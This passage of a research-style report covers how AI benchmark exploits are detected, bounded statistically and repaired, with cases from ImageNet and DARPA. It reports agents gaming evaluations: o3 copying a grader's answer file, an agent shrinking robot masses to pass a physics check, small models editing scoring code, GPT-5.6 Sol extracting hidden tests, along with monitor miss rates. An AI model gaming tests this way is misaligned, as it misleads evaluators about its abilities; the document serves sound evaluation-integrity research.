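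The alarm shows that the agent opened a file, which doesn't prove that it cheated. The researchers say that a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note only describes the contents. Without an added instruction, an agent that read the folder therefore broke no explicit rule. In one run without that instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. An agent might also open the files by accident while searching the whole working folder. But in a run where reading the files was banned, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban might not stop it from running them.

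How often a model uses one planted shortcut is also weak evidence of how often it will use other exploits. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models used exploits in 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more often than the other three but had the lowest exploit rate on ImpossibleBench.

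A file log could not have shown whether agents used the shortcuts in BAITBENCH, because the shortcuts were in the data itself. Prasad and colleagues relied on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and both models were also among the agents being judged.

### Instrumented runs

A transcript shows what an agent did but not always how that affected the score. If an agent edits a test file, for example, the transcript may not show whether the grader used the edited copy or a fresh one. An instrumented harness records such facts from outside the agent's control. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs which protected files the agent could see or change, what it submitted, what the grader ran on and where the final score came from.

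BenchShield gives each run one of four verdicts: the run was clean, the task had a weakness that the agent did not use, the agent used or tried a forbidden route, or the result is inconclusive because evidence is missing or contradictory.

A weak task can have both honest and dishonest runs. In one task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent solved it from the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and converted them to the right format. Both received full marks because the grader examined only the final file.

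Even detailed logs aren't always enough to identify an exploit. Another task asked for a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, run and jump. The agent's program contained a function that rewrote the robot's description, reducing the mass of its parts almost to zero so that nearly any movement would pass the physics check. The description changed only when the grader later ran the submitted program, not during the agent's run. BenchShield identified the exploit only because a language model also examined the program and the history of the agent's edits.

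Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs. It gave a verdict on 126 of them and was right on 121, so its reported accuracy is 96%. If undecided runs count as errors, the figure is 84%. Of the 60 runs with an exploit, it identified 50 and reached no verdict on 8. In the other 2, it found a weakness but wrongly concluded that it hadn't been used. The exploits were replays of cases that people had already identified, and many of the honest runs had guidance to keep them honest, so results on new runs could be worse. A full check costs $5 to $10 per run.

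The researchers also gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the outcome. It was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the exploits and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. This is worse than chance, which suggests both that the transcripts lacked evidence and that the model and the human reviewers disagreed about what counts as an exploit. The test used a sample of 40 transcripts, not the same 144 runs, so the 36% is not strictly comparable with the 96%. The model also did much worse than the judges in EvilGenie, where most of the evidence was in a short program.

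To study how exploits happen, Zheng and colleagues collected 456 transcripts from public sources containing more than 31,000 runs. Three people reviewed each transcript, and 314 (69%) contained an exploit.

That percentage applies only to the collection, because the researchers did not draw the 456 transcripts at random. They kept runs with complete records and included exploits that people had deliberately prompted as well as those that arose naturally. Most of the transcripts, 383, came from checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 ran on their tasks. Only 55 came from SkillsBench's 23,648 runs, and 48 of the 55 contained an exploit. If those 48 were the only exploits in SkillsBench, its rate would be 0.2%. If all 314 exploits in the collection were the only ones among the 31,000 runs, the overall rate would be about 1%. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody checked most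 of the other runs as closely, but the collection does not show how much higher.

In the collection, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents usually did legitimate work first, so a monitor that reads only the start of a transcript would miss most cases. In contrast, Roth and colleagues found that half of the first accesses to a planted folder came in the first quarter of the run. An agent that lists the files in its working folder at the start will see a planted folder immediately, but it may take much longer to discover a weakness in a grader.

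### What "no exploit found" supports

When a search finds nothing, the evaluator can put an upper limit on how common exploits are, and the limit depends on the detector's miss rate. Suppose that a share *r* of runs contain an exploit and that the detector misses a share *m* of them. It then finds an exploit in a given run with probability *r*(1 − *m*). The chance that it finds none in *n* independent runs is:

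(1 − *r*(1 − *m*))^*n*

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is approximately:

*r* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *m*))

When a detector finds no exploits in 100 runs, the upper limit this puts on the exploit rate depends on how many exploits the detector misses. The limit is about 3% for a perfect detector and 3.6% for one that misses one exploit in six, as METR's GPT-5 monitor does according to the figure Gabor and colleagues cite. It rises to 8.6% for a detector that misses 65%, as the transcript-only model did in BenchShield's test. Gemini missed every example of Kezendirane's unfamiliar exploit, and results from a detector that misses every exploit can't set any limit, no matter how many runs it checks.

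METR recorded no exploits in 55 of o3's runs on three RE-Bench tasks. If its checks caught every exploit, the 95% upper confidence limit on o3's exploit rate in those tasks would be about 5%. But METR checked only the high-scoring runs, and this method found three of an estimated six exploits by an older Claude model. If it also missed half of o3's exploits, the limit is about 11%.

The formula doesn't work for a single run, where the conclusion depends on how likely an exploit seemed beforehand. Suppose the organizer thought there was a 10% chance that a winning run contained an exploit, and a detector that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1.8% if the detector misses one exploit in six, but only to 6.7% if it misses 65% of them.

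Evaluators can measure a detector's miss rate only on exploits that someone has already found or planted. Any limit calculated from that rate therefore applies only to those kinds of exploits, and the detector may miss new kinds much more often.

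## How organizers rule on an exploit and repair the evaluation

Organizers who confirm an exploit must decide what to do with the result and whether to change the evaluation before anyone uses it again. Entrants want a fair comparison, and people who rely on the score want an accurate measurement. A ruling can help one group at the expense of the other.

### Six possible rulings

| Ruling | Fairness between entrants | Measurement |
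|---|---|---|
| Let the result stand | Fair if the rules allowed the exploit and everyone could have used it | The score stays too high |
| Score the run as a failure | Removes the gain, but costs an entrant that could have passed honestly | The score is often too low |
| Disqualify the entrant | Protects rivals, but can be harsh on an honest mistake | No score remains for that entrant |
| Rerun under repaired rules | Fair if every entrant reruns | Usually the best estimate, if the repair works |
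| Report several numbers | May leave the ranking unsettled | Shows how much depends on the treatment |
| Withdraw the result | Rivals no longer compete with a doubtful score | Removes a misleading number without replacing it |

Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) describes robots at the 2015 DARPA Finals, including MIT's Atlas, that earned a point by falling out of the vehicle or through the door, because they landed across the finish line for that task. The scoring was fair to rivals, since the line was in the same place for every team, but it measured performance poorly because it counted a fall as a successful exit. Cancelling the point would have penalized a team for doing what the rules rewarded.

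Terminal-Bench's organizers have used several of these rulings. They removed OB-1 and Pilot from the leaderboard but gave ForgeCode zeros only for the affected runs. Removing OB-1 protected its rivals, but readers were left without an estimate of how well the agent performed without the stored solutions.

Repeating only the runs that contained an exploit can introduce a new error. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks honestly, exploits a quarter and fails the rest. The evaluator closes the loophole and reruns the exploited quarter. If the agent has a 50% chance on each new attempt, its expected score is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 62.5%. An equally able agent that never used an exploit would get no second attempts and stay at 50%. Rerunning every task for every agent avoids this advantage.

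### Baidu and the ImageNet submission limit

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a contest in which programs identified objects in photographs. Between contests, researchers could test their programs by submitting predictions to a server that scored them against hidden answers. A notice on the server's page read, "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

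By 2015 the leading companies' error rates were very close. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, claimed a record low of 4.58%, while Google had reached 4.8% and Microsoft 4.94% (The Register, 2015).

The organizers noticed irregular activity on the server on May 14, 2015. Five days later, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit, and that the matter had been "brought to our attention". The announcement did not name the group or explain how the organizers had linked the accounts.

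In a second statement on June 2, the organizers reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014, and May 13, 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The submission limit would have allowed about 48 in those 24 weeks. The team had made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

The organizers contacted Baidu's team on May 17. After consulting senior researchers, they ruled on May 22 that the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They also asked the team to stay off the server and out of the challenge for 12 months, because new entries could build on the affected results. The request covered all the challenge's tasks because they shared some data. The organizers did not announce a formal ban.

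The team apologized for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu later found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed a team member it did not name.

The ruling on comparability did not depend on whether the team had meant to cheat, because a team can learn just as much about the test set from two hundred submissions made by mistake. The organizers did not estimate a corrected error rate, and said they could not help any team interpret its results while staying neutral.

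The 12-month exclusion is harder to justify on measurement grounds alone. If the test images stayed the same, what the team had learned about them would still be useful after a year. The exclusion makes more sense if it was also a penalty, or if the organizers expected newer methods to replace the affected ones by then.

### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test set

Even if the server never reveals an answer, every score gives the team some information about the answers. ImageNet's organizers said a team can use this information by submitting many similar programs and reporting the one that does best, or by using the test scores to decide which methods to develop further.

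The first of these gives a limited advantage. Suppose the test set has 100,000 images and a program's true error rate is 4.7%. The measured rate will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about:

√(0.047 × 0.953 / 100,000) ≈ 0.07 percentage points

If a team submits 200 equally good programs whose mistakes are independent, the best will typically appear about 0.18 points better than it is, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Even a team that kept to the 48 submissions the limit allowed could have gained about 0.15 points this way. But slightly different versions of the same program make many of the same mistakes, so the real gains would be smaller.

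Using the scores to guide later work can leak more about the hidden answers. In an extreme case, a team that knows nothing about the subject faces a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It submits 200 sheets of random answers, and each scores slightly above or below 50%. The team reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so every sheet now scores slightly above 50%. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

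With *k* sheets and *n* questions, the final score is approximately:

Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With 200 sheets and 1,000 questions, the score is about 64%, although the team would still get 50% on new questions. With 48 sheets, it would be about 57%. The gain is smaller on a larger test set. With 100,000 questions, 200 sheets would give only about 51.4%.

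Nothing suggests that Baidu's team did anything like this. A team can unintentionally get a milder form of the same advantage by keeping each change that improves its test score and dropping the rest, because some of those changes will help only on the test images. DARPA's cap on object reports in the Subterranean Challenge limited the same kind of leak.

### Current practice at METR, AISI and CAISI

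METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which helps it treat all models alike, though for GPT-5.6 Sol it reported results under all three treatments. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators who follow the same rule could therefore penalize the same model by different amounts.

AISI has people review transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes to check that cheating has not inflated the result. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published results. That assurance depends on the quality of the review, and AISI expects its methods may become less effective as models improve. The review also delays results. AISI does not explain how it scores runs in which it finds successful cheating.

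CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends putting the rules in the prompt and enforcing them. CAISI had found faults in its own prompts. On Cybench, it had not told models that looking up walkthroughs was forbidden. On CVE-Bench, it had banned them from looking up any further details about a vulnerability, although it thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable, since human researchers often do so.

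Under the new CVE-Bench prompt, models may download and inspect the source code but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability. They must use the named vulnerability, and crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. CAISI now puts rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints and suggestions. The clearer prompts reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewers.

If a prompt bans a method that people would reasonably use in real work, the score may understate what the model can do. An unenforced rule gives an advantage to models that ignore it. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others.

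When violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs after the evaluation. When they are common, it suggests adding a language-model judge that automatically marks them as failures. This saves work, but it can distort comparisons if an evaluator discards one model's few violating runs and scores another model's many violating runs as failures. Evaluators would do better to use one treatment for all models or publish scores under both treatments.

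CAISI also wants benchmark builders to specify what agents may use. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only from transcripts the others had published. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it lets models install software and visit approved sites, because models had often used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation.

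### Can a new rule apply to an old result?

CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt did not require models to use the named vulnerability, so GPT-4o broke no such rule when it overwhelmed a server with random data. The same run would count as a failure under the new prompt.

CAISI would be justified in no longer counting the old run as a success, because the run does not show that GPT-4o could use the vulnerability. But counting it as a failure would not show that GPT-4o was unable to use it, since the model might have tried the intended attack and succeeded if the rule had been clear. Rescoring would also favor models that happened to guess the unwritten rule. Rerunning all the models with the new prompt is therefore better than rescoring the old runs.

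The objection to a new rule is stronger when a prize is at stake. Teams in the Virtual Robotics Challenge chose between walking and crawling based on DARPA's definition of damage. If DARPA had changed that definition afterwards, some teams would have lost points for a choice they might not have made under the new definition.

Advance warning makes a rule change easier to defend. According to Popular Science, DARPA always warned that the rules of its Robotics Challenge would stay secret and could change until the end. A team can still adapt to a change made before the event, perhaps at some expense, but it can't redo a finished run. A general ban on exploiting the rules also gives teams a vague warning.

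The submission limit was already posted on the server's page, so Baidu could not complain that the rule was new. The organizers cited no preset penalty, which may be why they asked the team to stay away instead of banning it.

Organizers can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the award from the measurement. DARPA could have let the crawling teams keep their robots and funding, and published how many points each team had earned by crawling. A rule written after the event can fairly change what people conclude from a score, but it should not take away a prize that a team won under the original rules.

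Evaluators can also check old results for a newly discovered exploit if they kept the records. Outsiders used SWE-bench's public logs to find out how much the project-history loophole had affected leaderboard entries.

### Repairs with measured effects

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, first in an ordinary environment and then in a hardened one. The ordinary environment imitated common practice by keeping the scoring scripts and related files close to the agent's work.

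In one task, the agent had to search a 50 MB log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight commands. o3 instead looked through the folders, found the grader's answer file and copied the answers, using two commands. In the hardened environment, o3 could not reach that file and searched the log as intended.

The hardened environment also protected the files used in scoring, rejected badly formed output, checked each step and varied the intermediate results so that agents could not predict them. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The reduction of 87.7% that Thaman reports is relative:

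(6.5 − 0.8) / 6.5 ≈ 87.7%

The rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Protecting the scoring process had the largest effect of any single measure. In relative terms, it reduced the rate by 41.5%, while restricting file access reduced it by 36.9%.

The models completed 82.8% of tasks correctly, down from 83.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. If every prevented exploit had turned a failure into a pass, the success rate should have fallen by about 5.7 points. Either the models could do most of these tasks honestly, or many of the exploits had not produced correct answers. Thaman's grader recalculated the answers outside the agent's environment, so an exploit did not guarantee a pass.

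The exploit rates that Thaman lists for the 13 models average about 4.6%, so the 6.5% seems to come from a different mix of runs. The reduction would still be large if measured from 4.6%. It is less certain how well the repairs would work on newer models, since those tested date from 2024 and 2025, or on harder tasks. On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Thaman expects hardening to bring smaller gains as models find subtler exploits.

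Wang and colleagues tested whether repaired benchmarks resist new exploits. They gave the exploits and flaws that BenchJack had found to a coding agent, which tried to fix each benchmark. One round of fixes stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched the repaired benchmarks. Only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

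The difference came mainly from the benchmarks' design. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, deleting the file that BenchJack used to change the test results stops one exploit, but the agent's code still runs alongside the tests and may interfere in another way. A lasting repair would have to separate the agent's code from the tests.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repair and renewed attack, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. These were the easier cases, and zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit. Repairs can also make a benchmark reject legitimate solutions, so evaluators need to check that these still pass.

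### The cost of a protected evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much protecting an evaluation slows it down. Its agents tried to improve machine-learning programs that assessed credit risk, classified images or detected whether a text was positive. An agent could cheat by changing the code that calculated its score or by training its program on the test data.

The researchers first used scripted attacks to test the defences. Scoring each program with a clean copy of the evaluator, kept outside the agent's workspace, stopped every attack on the scoring code but none of the attacks that used test data. Blocking access to the test data during training stopped all the attacks that used that data but none of the others. Using both defences stopped all the attacks.

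They then asked two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, to improve the score, without telling them to cheat. The agents edited the evaluation code in about half of the runs and never tried to use the test data. With a protected evaluator, none of the edits affected the score. A protected evaluator therefore makes the score more reliable, but it doesn't stop agents from trying to cheat.

Protecting the evaluator increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of defences added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger. The slowdown is modest in return for a score that the agent can't rewrite, although it could be different for larger models and longer tasks.

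### Surprise tasks and hidden tests

Organizers can also make exploits harder to prepare by keeping part of the evaluation secret. DARPA included a surprise task in each round of its 2015 Finals. New Atlas reported that the aim was to stop teams from programming their robots for the course in advance. Before the event, IEEE Spectrum reported that the task would involve handling something without having to move around, but that DARPA would not reveal it until the event. According to Robohub, robots had to throw a lever on the first day and move a power cord from one socket to another on the second.

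Hidden tests for agents serve a similar purpose, but they usually check the same work in more ways. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) showed coding agents tests that check each feature of a program separately, and hid tests that combine the features as a user might.

A robot team sees the surprise task when it has to perform it, so the task tests how well the team and robot adapt, whereas an agent should never see its hidden tests and so has to write a program that works in general. DARPA also made only one of its eight tasks a surprise, so a team could still prepare closely for the other seven. The surprise task didn't stop a robot from earning a point by falling across a line.

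Secret tasks and hidden tests can both lose their secrecy. After teams threw the lever on the first day, DARPA needed a new task for the second. Hidden tests can stay secret longer, but repeated scoring gradually leaks information about them, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a way to extract some of METR's hidden tests directly.

Hidden tests may also lead agents to take shortcuts. In Thaman's longer tasks, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman attributes the rise to agents taking shortcuts when they can't check their own work. The fifth step also came after more work than the earlier ones, which could account for part of the rise.

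### Rerunning an evaluation

Evaluators can usually rerun an agent after a repair because the agent and the test environment are both software. They can restore the original files, start the agent with no memory of its earlier attempt, and repeat the whole benchmark, paying only for the computing.

*Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks. In a rerun after the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The defects had mostly caused honest solutions to fail. Closing a loophole could change the order much more, because some agents use exploits far more often than others.

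A live contest is much harder to repeat. To rerun the 2015 Finals, DARPA would have had to bring 23 teams back to Pomona, some with robots damaged in falls. The second final would also have been a different test, because the teams would have known the course and the surprise tasks and could have spent the intervening weeks improving their robots.

The Virtual Robotics Challenge would have been easier to repeat because its robots and courses were software. DARPA could have changed the simulator so that crawling damaged the hands. But the robots' human operators would have remembered the first round and needed time to prepare for the new rules.

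Agent evaluations can't always be repeated either. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, and if the answers have leaked, the evaluator also needs new tasks. For a clean comparison after Baidu's breach, ImageNet's organizers would have had to score every team's program on images that no team had tested against.
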